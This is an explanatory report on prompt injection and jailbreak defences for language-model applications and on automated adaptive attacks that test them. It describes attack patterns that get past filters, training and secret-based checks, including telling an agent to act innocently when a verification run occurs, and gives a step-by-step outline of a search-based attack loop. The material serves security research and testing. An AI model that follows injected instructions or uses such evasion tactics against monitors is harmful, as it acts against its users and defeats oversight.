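# Testing the defences of language-model applications with automated adaptive attacks: security and usefulness

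## What are prompt attacks, and how do defences try to stop them?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers build LLM applications by adding written instructions, access to data, filters, and tools to a model. Tools are functions that let the model's output trigger actions, such as sending a message. Anyone who can get text into the model's input may be able to change what the application does. A prompt attack is text written to make the application do something its developer or user did not intend, and a defence is anything a developer adds to make such attacks fail. Many vendors and researchers claim that their defences work. Testing such a claim requires checking both whether the defence stops an attacker who keeps trying and whether the application still does its job for everyone else.

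*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) analyses an assistant that reads its user's email, sends messages on the user's behalf and edits a calendar. The user might ask it where a project stands, have it tell regular collaborators about a holiday, or have it answer an email with whatever information the sender wants. All of these tasks require the assistant to read text written by people other than its user.

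### How text reaches the model

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's email. The model's input begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions on the assistant's purpose and tools, followed by the user's request. The model then produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its settings. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the text of the emails to the same input, usually called the context. The model uses the whole context to generate its next step, which may be another tool call or the summary.

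*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the vulnerability to this shared context. The developer and the user have the right to direct the assistant, and the sender of an email does not, but only textual labels separate their words. The model receives these labels as text too, so attackers can imitate them. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. The top teams often copied the markers that open a user's turn into their emails, so that the model would mistake part of the email for a new request from the user.

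Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a carelessly written program runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the form's contents as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models have no equivalent protection, because a model only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from the tokens so far, with no separate channel for commands that a developer could close to outsiders. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can persuade to use them, and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, since they may never eliminate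 them. OpenAI, which sells assistants of this type, also wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that a complete solution is unlikely. The lack of a guarantee doesn't establish how often attacks succeed against a given application, which only testing can measure.

### Attackers and victims

In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the application is likely to read, such as web pages, code repositories or documents, without interacting with the application directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. Email is an even easier route, since the attacker can simply send it. The victim is usually the user, whose assistant does the damage with the user's permissions. To attack an email assistant, an outsider only needs to send the user an email or a calendar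 invitation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect such attackers to try to leak information from the mailbox or calendar, send messages in the user's name (asking a colleague to approve a payment, for example), or delete and hide mail that the user needs to see.

Such attacks have reached commercial products. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite CVE-2025-32711, an entry Microsoft issued in the public catalogue of software flaws for an email-based injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It posed as a routine follow-up about staff restructuring and said the assistant had permission to submit an employee's name and address to an external site. With one user request, the attack worked in half of OpenAI's trials. In a demonstration from OpenAI's testing of its Atlas browser, the user asked for an out-of-office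 reply, but the agent came upon a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. Evidence about criminal use is thinner. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (October 2026) relays findings by the security vendor Barracuda about phishing messages that contain a lure for the human reader and hidden text for the assistant that summarises the inbox. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

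In a direct prompt attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the email assistant's user has little reason to do this, because the assistant can only access what the user already can. Users have an incentive to attack when they want something different from what the developer wants. For example, a shopper might talk a car dealer's chatbot into quoting a huge discount, which harms the dealer, or get a shop's chatbot to cancel someone else's order, which harms another customer.

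Jailbreaks are direct attacks in which the user tries to get content that the model's developer trained it to refuse, such as advice on crime or on biological, chemical or cyber attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by who is harmed. A jailbreak mostly produces material that is dangerous to the public, while a prompt injection harms a specific user by leaking their data or deleting their files.

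Researchers use the terms for these attacks differently. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, prefer "prompt attack" as the general term because some writers use "prompt injection" only for indirect attacks, whereas Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use "prompt injection" for both direct and indirect attacks. Some attacks are also hard to classify as direct or indirect. Greshake and colleagues describe a user who copies text containing hidden instructions from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot. The user enters the text, but a third party wrote it and the user is harmed. When designing a defence, who wrote the text and whom it harms matter more than how it reached the chatbot.

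### Where defences act

Wang and colleagues collected 41 papers on defences against prompt injection that had appeared by October 2025. Eighteen of the defences act on the text that enters or leaves the model, seven on the model itself, and sixteen on the actions that follow from its output. All 41 are meant to stop actions the user never asked for, and none protects against attacks that only stall an assistant, for instance by sending it into an endless loop.

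The easiest defence is to add instructions. In the system prompt, the developer tells the model to treat emails as information and never as commands, and marks where each email begins and ends. A method called spotlighting makes this marking harder to miss or forge. In the version that Abdelnabi and colleagues deployed, software wrapped the emails in delimiters with a random suffix and replaced the spaces between words with a short random string, and the prompt told the model to follow no instructions in text marked that way. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the last instruction in the context is the legitimate one. Both methods make the model more likely to give legitimate instructions more weight than untrusted text, but neither can guarantee it.

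A filter is a second program that checks what goes into or comes out of the assistant's model. An input filter examines each email before the model processes it and blocks the ones it classifies as attacks; an output filter examines the reply or the proposed tool call. Many filters are small language models trained on examples of attacks and of ordinary text, and others are large models prompted to look for injections. PromptArmor, which Wang and colleagues class as a filter, looks for the suspicious passage itself and, according to *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), removes it before the main model receives the text. TaskTracker, another defence in the LLMail-Inject contest, instead compares the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) before and after it processes the emails, and flags a shift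 that suggests a change of task. OpenAI doubts that input filters can catch well-developed attacks, because recognising a plausible but false business email is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it needs.

Training changes the model so that it resists attacks without outside help. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) summarises OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, in which every input carries a privilege level (system, developer, user or tool response) and training teaches the model to follow the higher level when instructions conflict. StruQ and SecAlign similarly separate the user's instruction and the data into two slots, and reshape the training examples so that the model learns to act on the instruction slot and ignore commands in the data slot (*AgentSys*, 2026). *AgentSys* also notes that an assistant is useful because its model is good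 at following instructions in context, but that improvement in this skill has made models more susceptible to injected instructions. The resistance that training produces is a learned tendency and may not carry over to attacks unlike those in the training data.

Some checks rely on a secret. Before the assistant handles an email, Data Sentinel gives a separate detector model a random key, tells it to repeat the key and ignore whatever follows, and then appends the email. If the detector returns the key, the email has apparently not diverted it, and the check passes the email as safe. Otherwise, the check flags the email. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a structural weakness in this scheme. The key sits in the same context as the email, so an attacker who knows the method can write text that makes the model return the key and also carry out the injected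 task. MELON, another such check, runs the assistant twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a harmless request for a summary of what the tools returned. If the assistant tries to send the same message in both runs, the instruction to send it must have come from the emails, because the second run did not include the user's request. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about the substitute request.

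Nasr and colleagues got past examples of every kind of defence described so far (instructions, filters, training and secrets) with attacks tailored to each one. Their twelve targets did not include designs that limit what untrusted text can cause. Developers who use these designs assume that an email may well fool the model, and arrange the software around it so that little harm results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a strict rule that once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

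One defence is to have the assistant plan before it reads any untrusted data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the assistant fixes two steps, reading the calendar and sending a message to the boss's address, before it opens the calendar. A malicious calendar entry then can't add a third step or redirect the message, but it can still corrupt the message's contents. Another design divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text such as emails, which are processed by a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answer is stored in a named variable. The privileged model can pass this variable to a tool without seeing its contents, and conventional software fills in the value when the call runs. An attacker may still control the wording of a reply that the quarantined model drafts.

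The developer can also set simpler limits, such as requiring the user to confirm each outgoing message. This works if the user looks carefully and the stolen data is not hidden in invisible characters. The developer can also disable the assistant's powerful tools whenever it processes mail from strangers, as David C recommends.

How much such designs limit an agent depends on its tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant will very rarely need untrusted text to determine which actions it takes, so planning first should not limit it much. Wang and colleagues stress the opposite case, in which an agent has to discover what to do from what it reads. Both can be right about different users. An assistant can plan its actions in advance if a user asks it to "send my schedule to my boss", but it has to read the manager's request first if the user says "deal with whatever my manager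 asked for this morning".

### What a test has to measure

Security claims mean little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can observe. In the LLMail-Inject contest, the attacker wanted the assistant to send a particular message, could change one email, and knew which defences were running but not the system prompt or the exact names of the tools. Participants couldn't see the assistant's replies, but the organisers told them which stages of an attempt had worked. Wallace and colleagues let their automated attacker alter a single tool response or a few unprivileged files. It could query the target a limited number of times and sometimes saw a full record of what the target did, which is far more feedback than the sender of a phishing email would normally get.

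The usual measure of security is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches its goal within a stated number of attempts. The definition includes the number of attempts because an attacker that fails on the first attempt may succeed on the fiftieth.

A static attack comes from a fixed list written before the test began. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence or changes in response to how the defended application behaves. The ASR against the same filter can therefore be low for old emails from a public collection but high for an attacker who rewrites each email after it fails.

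Testing with either kind of attack does not show how a defence affects legitimate users. Benign utility is how well the defended application does legitimate tasks when no attack is present, such as writing an accurate summary or booking a meeting on the right day. Over-restriction is the damage a defence does to legitimate requests by blocking them, refusing them or answering them worse. Abdelnabi and colleagues set the classifiers in their contest to raise false alarms on fewer than 5 per cent of harmless test items. At a rate just under that limit, a user who receives a hundred emails a day would still have four or five wrongly flagged.

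An email assistant that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, because no attacker can make it leak a document or send a forged message, however many attempts the threat model allows. On a security test alone, it would beat every defence described above, but it would be useless because it would never summarise an email or move a meeting. Pfister and colleagues use the example of a defence that blocks all inputs to show why developers have to measure usefulness alongside security.

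Nobody would release that assistant, but milder versions of it can be mistaken for good defences. Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress content the agent reads, and few of the benchmark tasks depend on that content. For example, a filter that discards every email containing a request would stop many injections, but it would also discard a colleague's request to move a meeting.

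## Why is resisting known attacks weak evidence that a defence works?

Developers often test a new defence on prompt attacks that others have published. Nasr and colleagues cite xAI and Meta's Llama team among those reporting such tests. If a filter for the email assistant blocks every injection in a public collection, its developer knows how it handles those emails. But an attacker can write a new email and keep revising it, so how well the filter protects the user depends on the best email the attacker can come up with.

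There are reasons to doubt that the filter would also stop emails unlike those in the collection. The collected attacks worked on earlier models, and a newer model may resist them without any filter. Many developers also use published attacks to build their defences, for instance as training examples, so the test partly repeats the training. In most of machine learning, a system that has overfitted to known cases (learned their particular features too closely) is still somewhat useful, because new cases tend to resemble old ones. Nasr and colleagues argue that security can't rely on this, because people can invent an unlimited number of attacks and real ones will differ from the examples.

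The attacker also has an easier job than the defender. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. So a fixed list of attacks is quite informative when a defence fails on it, but much less so when the defence passes.

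The best possible attacker's ASR is the share of test cases on which at least one attack allowed by the threat model succeeds. A fixed list includes only some of those attacks, so its ASR can be lower than this but never higher. Averaging each attack's results separately can also make the ASR too low. If one attack works on half the cases and another works on the other half, each has an ASR of 50 per cent, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every case. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend picking the best attack for each case before averaging.

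### From ciphers to image classifiers

The assumption of a well-informed attacker comes from cryptography. In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". After a leak, replacing a key is much easier than redesigning every device that uses it.

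Machine-learning researchers came to the same view after a series of failed defences for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that it looks unchanged to a person, but the classifier now mislabels it. Attackers usually find these images with gradients. They calculate how changing each pixel slightly would affect the classifier's error, move every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times.

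Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, had accepted in 2018. The designers of all nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven of the defences spoiled the gradient calculation without making the classifier much harder to fool, an effect that Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. One of the seven resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. The classifier was still 32.8 per cent accurate under its designers' strongest attack, and they dismissed an attack covering more of the random choices as computationally impossible. When Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, their attack reduced accuracy to zero. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

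Thermometer encoding, a defence that changes how the classifier represents pixel values, shows how a weak test can make a defence worse. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacks on itself, and reported 80 per cent accuracy under their own attack. Under the attack of Athalye and colleagues, accuracy was 30 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for adversarial training without the encoding. The designers had trained the classifier on the same weak attack they used to test it, so it had never learned to resist a stronger one. The two defences whose claims held up both used adversarial training without obfuscated gradients.

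Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive only if someone constructs it after the defence is completely specified. If the developer then changes the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and the test has to start again.

Researchers adopted this advice quickly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got around all thirteen of the recent defences they chose from major conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way. Many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. The designers agreed that the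 attacks worked in twelve cases and did not reply in the other.

So a developer's report of an "adaptive" test isn't enough, because the test may have been poor. Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. Later work on language models qualifies this conclusion, because software can now do most of the searching, though people still choose the attack and decide how to score its progress against each defence.

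Image classifiers remain hard to defend. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training is still effective, but it reduces accuracy on ordinary images and scales poorly to large models. Other methods have a mathematical guarantee, but it typically covers only the smallest of the changes that a person would fail to notice.

### Twelve defences for language models

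In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that people working on language models had forgotten this. Researchers had tested most published defences against either a fixed list of attacks or a general-purpose attack algorithm that nobody had adapted to the defence. The group chose twelve defences, picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each one, and gave it plenty of computing power. One automated attack was a search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts based on their results. Another used reinforcement learning (RL) to train the attacking model itself.

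Five of the twelve defences are familiar from the email assistant: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, StruQ, Data Sentinel and MELON. RPO is a protective prompt that its designers optimised against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers trains a model so that its internal activity is disrupted when it starts to produce harmful content, and MetaSecAlign is a Llama model with extra training against injections. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers that filter text, and Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google.

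Nasr and colleagues used the same benchmarks as the original designers and added some of their own. AgentDojo, the most common one, gives an agent a simulated office task that includes planted text meant to trigger a different action. HarmBench consists of requests for harmful content. StruQ's benchmark tests whether an attacker can make the model print a chosen phrase, and OpenPromptInject tests whether an attacker can replace one text-processing task with another. In the table, the fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard injection template, so most defences tested on other benchmarks have no figure for it. The AgentDojo results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro unless the row names another model.

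| Type | Defence | Benchmark | Automated attack | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Spotlighting | AgentDojo | Search | 28% | 99% |
| Instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | Search | 21% | 95% |
| Instructions | RPO | HarmBench | RL; gradient | – | 98%; 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | RL | – | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Chosen phrase | RL | – | 100% |
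| Training | MetaSecAlign (its own model) | AgentDojo | Search | 2% as first reported, 5% in the rerun | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | AgentDojo | Search | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | AgentDojo | Search | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | AgentDojo | Search | 0% | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | AgentDojo | Search | 28% | 90% |
| Secret | Data Sentinel | OpenPromptInject | RL | Designers reported almost no missed attacks | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
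| Secret | MELON (Llama 3.3 70B) | AgentDojo | Search | 23% | 76%; 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Most of the defences' designers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The fixed and search attacks differ most in success rate when a developer adds instructions to a model that already resists the standard template. With MetaSecAlign as the underlying model, the fixed attack succeeded in 1 per cent of cases against Spotlighting and 4 per cent against Prompt Sandwiching, while the search attack succeeded in 99 per cent against both.

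The successful attacks usually exploited gaps in the particular defence. Because Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, the search attack presented the malicious action as a step the assistant had to complete before it could fulfil that request. Against StruQ, the attacker's text imitated instructions from the system. Texts that got past the filters often resembled routine office policy and contained no obvious attempt to override anything. MELON runs the agent a second time with a request for a summary, so the attacker told the agent to behave innocently when asked to summarise and to carry out the malicious action otherwise. A list of attacks compiled before the defence existed would include these only by luck.

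Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures are not comparable across defences, because the benchmarks, attacks and underlying models differ. PIGuard's 71 per cent and StruQ's 100 per cent do not show that PIGuard is the better defence. The study also left out defences that plan all actions before reading untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection could not have succeeded against them. The results are therefore evidence against defences that depend on a model recognising or resisting malicious text.

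The fixed attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer who relied on that test could not have told whether any defence was helping. The search attack succeeded in 75 per cent of cases with no defence, 47 per cent with Spotlighting, 49 per cent with PIGuard and 81 per cent with Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues say that defences based on instructions add no robustness, which fits the results for the other three models better than the Spotlighting result for GPT-5 Mini. They believe a larger budget would raise the attack's success rate against GPT-5 Mini too. The search attack's results varied a lot from run to run and covered only 80 scenarios, so the apparent benefit may be partly due to chance.

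### Is it adaptation or just a stronger attack?

An experiment from March 2025 helps to show whether these defences lost simply because Nasr and colleagues used more computing power than earlier testers. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on two agents built on small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The defences included filters, warnings in the prompt, delimiters, repeating the user's request, paraphrasing the untrusted text, and further training. The attacker could read the internal workings of both the agent and the defence, and could add an optimised string of characters to each injected instruction.

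One of the filters measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model, to catch the gibberish that optimisation tends to produce. When Zhan and colleagues optimised their strings against the undefended Vicuna agent and then switched the filter on, the attack succeeded in 24 per cent of cases. When they used a method that also keeps the string readable, it succeeded in 76 per cent. Against paraphrasing on the Llama agent, the attack success rate rose from 8 to 54 per cent once the string was designed to survive the paraphrase. Both versions of each attack used heavy optimisation, so much of the difference came from targeting the defence. In most cases, the strings designed for a particular defence were also the most effective against it.

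Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time against each of the eight defences. Without any defence, ordinary injections had succeeded in 56 per cent of cases on the Vicuna agent and only 9 per cent on the Llama agent. Those injections were plain instructions with no optimised string, so the 9 per cent figure doesn't show that the defences made the Llama agent easier to attack. One of the filters was a classifier from Protect AI, a company whose product later appeared among the twelve. The classifier flagged 61 per cent of the plain injections, but only 1 per cent of the optimised injections aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10 per cent of those aimed at the Llama agent.

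The study by Zhan and colleagues is narrower than that of Nasr and colleagues. It used 100 of the 1,054 cases in a benchmark and two small models, and it did not test combinations of defences or the effect on ordinary users. It also gave the attacker more access than anyone would have to a commercial assistant.

### A defence broken and rebuilt

JBShield is a defence against jailbreaks that its designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. It checks a model's activations for two signals, one for toxic requests and one for jailbreaks, and flags an input only if both exceed their thresholds. *JBShield* (2025) describes three kinds of adaptive attack, with 50 jailbreak prompts for each model, and reports exceptional robustness against all of them. On Llama-3-8B, attacks based on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a common algorithm for optimising strings, had an attack success rate (ASR)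 of zero.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, tested JBShield again on the same model. Ordinary GCG again failed to evade the detector. They then optimised strings to suppress the model's tendency to refuse, but succeeded in only 6.1 per cent of cases because JBShield still caught almost everything. Next they targeted the detector directly. Lowering the toxic signal alone gave an ASR of 50 per cent, though about half the strings that evaded the detector produced no harmful answer. Combining the two aims gave an ASR of 53.4 per cent in their main experiments. The jailbreak signal remained active for every string the combined attack produced, but JBShield flags an input only when both signals are active.

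Derya and Sunar count successes among the 88 prompts for which the optimisation produced a candidate string, so 53.4 per cent means 47 of the original 100 prompts. The ASR was 30.7 per cent with JBShield's second component in place, which adjusts the model's activations to steer it towards a safe answer. Both figures are far above the zero that the designers reported.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how strongly the model leans towards refusal at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives fifteen numbers. It flags an input if these numbers fit neither the usual pattern for harmless requests nor the one for openly harmful requests. RTV caught all 164 strings the researchers had generated against JBShield. They also designed new attacks with full knowledge of RTV, and the best had an ASR of 7 per cent and needed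 about thirteen times as many optimisation steps.

This is a better test than most defences receive, but the result is as provisional as JBShield's zero once was, because the designers attacked their own defence and mostly failed. The best attack averaged 514 steps out of a maximum of 600, so it was often still searching when it reached the limit. Derya and Sunar doubt that more steps would help much, because the successful attempts finished early and hiding from RTV conflicts with suppressing refusal. Nobody has yet shown whether another attacker could do both. On older attacks, RTV is sometimes the weaker defence. It detected 58 per cent of the prompts from PAIR, an attack that writes fluent text, compared with 77 per cent for JBShield. A developer who compared the two on known attacks could easily choose the one that is easier to break with an adaptive attack.

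### Are these attackers realistic?

Critics often object that these tests give the attacker knowledge that no outsider has. Athalye and colleagues accept that developers can keep some things secret, but hold that any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the defence's design and training method and send it queries. Many of the defences are also public. The results suggest that secrecy protects a defence less than one might hope. The search attack had a 76 per cent success rate against MELON without any information about how MELON worked, because some of the attack's texts happened to trigger the malicious action only in the first run. Model Armor, which is proprietary, failed in 90 per cent of cases.

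A stronger objection is that the tests gave the attacker more feedback than some real attackers get. In the filter tests, the search attack received the filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. The sender of a phishing email gets neither, and may never learn whether the assistant opened the message. The objection has some force when the attacker has to practise on the victim, but it is much weaker for a product that anyone can buy, because the attacker can practise on their own account.

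Nasr and colleagues say they set out to test whether each defence works, rather than measure how hard it is to break. They contrast a cipher that no existing computer could break with a defence that a cluster of processors could break in a day, which they don't regard as secure. Their attacks rarely needed that much computing power. The search attack could make 800 queries per case, but its successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting took a median of 14, compared with 13 when there was no defence.

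Some defences slowed the attacker. PIGuard raised the median number of queries on Gemini to 46, and MELON raised it on GPT-5 Mini from 58 to 110. These medians leave out the cases in which the attack never succeeded, so they understate the attacker's effort. If every query is an email that a person might notice and report, a hundred attempts are much riskier for the attacker than a dozen. A developer could reasonably value a defence for slowing attackers, as long as the claim is about the number of attempts and a test supports it.

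The last objection is that most attackers are not experts, so a defence that stops amateurs is worth having. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can block unsophisticated attacks and call them a useful but limited part of a wider defence. A fixed list of known attacks is a sensible test for this purpose, and it shows large differences between defences. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON each cut the success rate of the standard template from 30 per cent to zero, although both also made the agent less useful. PromptGuard cut it only to 26 per cent and Spotlighting to 28, so neither did much even against an attacker who copies a well-known text. But once a skilled attacker has found an email that gets past PIGuard and posted it online, amateurs can copy that too.

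## How is an automated adaptive test run?

An automated adaptive test needs an application to attack, a program that writes the attacks, and a way to give that program feedback on each attempt. Developers can't safely run the test on a live email assistant, because a successful attack would send a real message or delete a real file. They build a copy to attack instead, but the results are a poor guide to the product's security if the copy differs in ways that affect attacks.

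### Building the test environment

The copy of the product uses the same model, system prompt and tools, but the tools act on simulated accounts. For example, the mailbox and calendar belong to an invented employee, and the email tool adds each message to a simulated outbox instead of sending it. AgentDojo provides such environments for an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the workplace chat service Slack. It combines 97 user tasks with tasks for an attacker. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) attacked several models on all 949 combinations.

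The tester then decides where attacker text may enter. For the email assistant, this could be the body of an email, an attachment or a calendar invitation. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. It lists an agent's tools, data sources and file types, then marks the tools that bring in text from outsiders and those that can do damage, such as by sending messages or running commands. It treats each combination of a source and a tool as a separate route, since a tool that searches a mailbox may handle a malicious email differently from one that summarises it.

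PI-Hunter keeps the attack text fixed and varies the user's requests, searching for ordinary requests that lead the agent to instructions someone has already planted. It temporarily blocks each route it finds so that later requests explore others. The user's request matters in every test of indirect injection because a malicious email, for example, has no effect until the assistant opens it.

The attacker also needs a goal that is harmless but easy to check. In AgentDojo, one such goal is to make the assistant send a short greeting to a particular address. An assistant that does this on a stranger's instructions might also forward a confidential document. After each run, a program inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the outbox contains the right message to the right person, so a reply that only sounds obedient doesn't count. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) points out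 that the agent has to choose the correct tool and fill in valid details, such as the exact amount of a bank transfer.

The copy should include the product's filters and permissions, because they can determine whether an attack succeeds. Chen and colleagues accessed Claude 3.5 Sonnet through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, and this added a filter from Amazon. They think the filter probably explains part of the model's low ASR, so the same model might give a different result without it. The copy should also include any confirmation step. Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which broke the test because AgentDojo is designed for agents that act immediately. If the product asks such questions, the copy needs a simulated user to answer them.

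The copy can have the same permissions as the original without being connected to real systems. For example, the assistant can have permission to email anyone while every message goes to the simulated outbox. This isolation matters even when the attacker's goal is harmless, because an attack that only partly works may send a message to the wrong address or delete the wrong file. Yin and colleagues used only public benchmarks and models in a controlled environment, with no real users or private data. Wang, Yin and colleagues took the same precaution in *Agent Against Agent* (2026).

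### What the attacker sees and how often it can try

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and can inspect its activations and calculate gradients. With black-box access and probabilities, the attacker can only send inputs and see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. With generation-only access, the attacker sees only the finished text.

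The tester also has to decide how much of the agent's transcript the attacker can see. A full transcript shows which emails the assistant opened, what the filter decided, and which tools the assistant called with which settings. Wang and colleagues let their attacker see every step during training, but only the final output and a success signal during the test. They consider this realistic because the code of many agents is public, so an attacker can practise on a close copy.

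The attempt budget is the number of times the attacker may query the target for each test case. Nasr and colleagues allowed their search attack 800 queries, and Chen and colleagues allowed 260. Wang and colleagues allowed only ten, but their system had already been trained on other cases. A budget that counts only queries made during the test omits this training, so a report should also give the number of training queries.

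The test software should log every candidate text, the version of the application it attacked, the full transcript, the filter's verdicts, the state of the accounts afterwards and the score. The attacking program uses part of this record to write the next candidate. Developers need the rest to find out why an attack worked and to repeat it after a fix. They also need it to check the scoring, because a candidate can score highly without achieving the attack's goal. Nasr and colleagues inspected their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

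### The four-step loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps:

1. **Propose.** The attacker writes one or more candidate texts.
2. **Score.** The test software places each candidate in the application, runs the user's task and measures how close the attacker came to its goal.
3. **Select.** The attacker keeps the most promising candidates.
4. **Update.** The attacker changes how it will write the next candidates, for example by adding the best attempts to its instructions or by adjusting its own weights.

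The loop repeats until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. People who attack a system by hand also try a text, look at the response and revise it.

Nasr and colleagues' search attack uses an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidate attacks over many generations. A language model called the mutator receives some earlier attempts and their results, then writes new versions. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the mutator, with its largest reasoning budget, and asked for eight candidates at a time, so 800 queries allowed a hundred generations. The mutator's fixed instructions describe the attacker's goal, the tool calls that would achieve it and the feedback the mutator will receive.

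The test software runs each candidate against the target and records the response. A separate model, the critic, then rates the attempt from 1 to 10. The mutator receives both the rating and the target's output, which helps it identify what went wrong.

If the algorithm kept only the highest-rated candidates, the population could soon consist of slight variations on one idea. Nasr and colleagues reduce this risk with MAP-Elites, which stores candidates in a grid by length and by how much they differ from the others. Each cell holds only the best candidate of its type, so a short, unusual one can survive even if a long, conventional one has a higher rating. The algorithm also divides the population into separate groups called islands. The mutator receives a mixture of top-rated and randomly chosen candidates.

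Nasr and colleagues doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm has much effect overall, though a simpler version with a single pool of candidates did somewhat worse in a few settings. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. It tried encodings, other languages, different file formats and imitation system logs, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy. Its advantage was fitting known strategies to a particular defence and task.

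### Three rounds against the email assistant

Suppose the email assistant has an input filter and a system prompt that tells the model to treat emails as information. The user asks for a summary of the morning's email. The attacker controls one email and wants the assistant to send a test code to a simulated outside address. After each attempt, the mutator receives the filter's verdict, the tool calls, the summary and a rating from the critic. The ratings in this example are invented.

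In the first round, the email openly orders the assistant to send the code. The filter blocks it with high confidence, so the model never receives it, and the critic scores the attempt 1 out of 10. The transcript shows that the attack failed at the filter, so the mutator changes the wording first. It keeps the goal but rewrites the email as an ordinary notice about office procedure.

The new email gets past the filter in the second round. The assistant mentions the notice in its summary but doesn't send anything, and the critic gives the attempt a 4. The email doesn't need to look more innocent, since the filter has already let it through. The assistant treated the notice as news for the user, so the mutator now presents sending the code as a step needed to finish the summary, much as the search attack did against Prompt Sandwiching.

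In the third round, the assistant calls the email tool but sends the code to the apparent author of the notice. The outbox check fails because the recipient is wrong. The critic gives the attempt an 8, since the assistant chose the right tool and included the right code. The mutator can now keep almost all of the text and change only how it specifies the address.

An attacker that received only the final summary would learn much less from the same three attempts. It couldn't tell in the first round whether the filter had blocked the email or the model had ignored it. In the third round, it might receive an ordinary summary and never learn that the assistant had sent a message.

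### When almost every attempt fails

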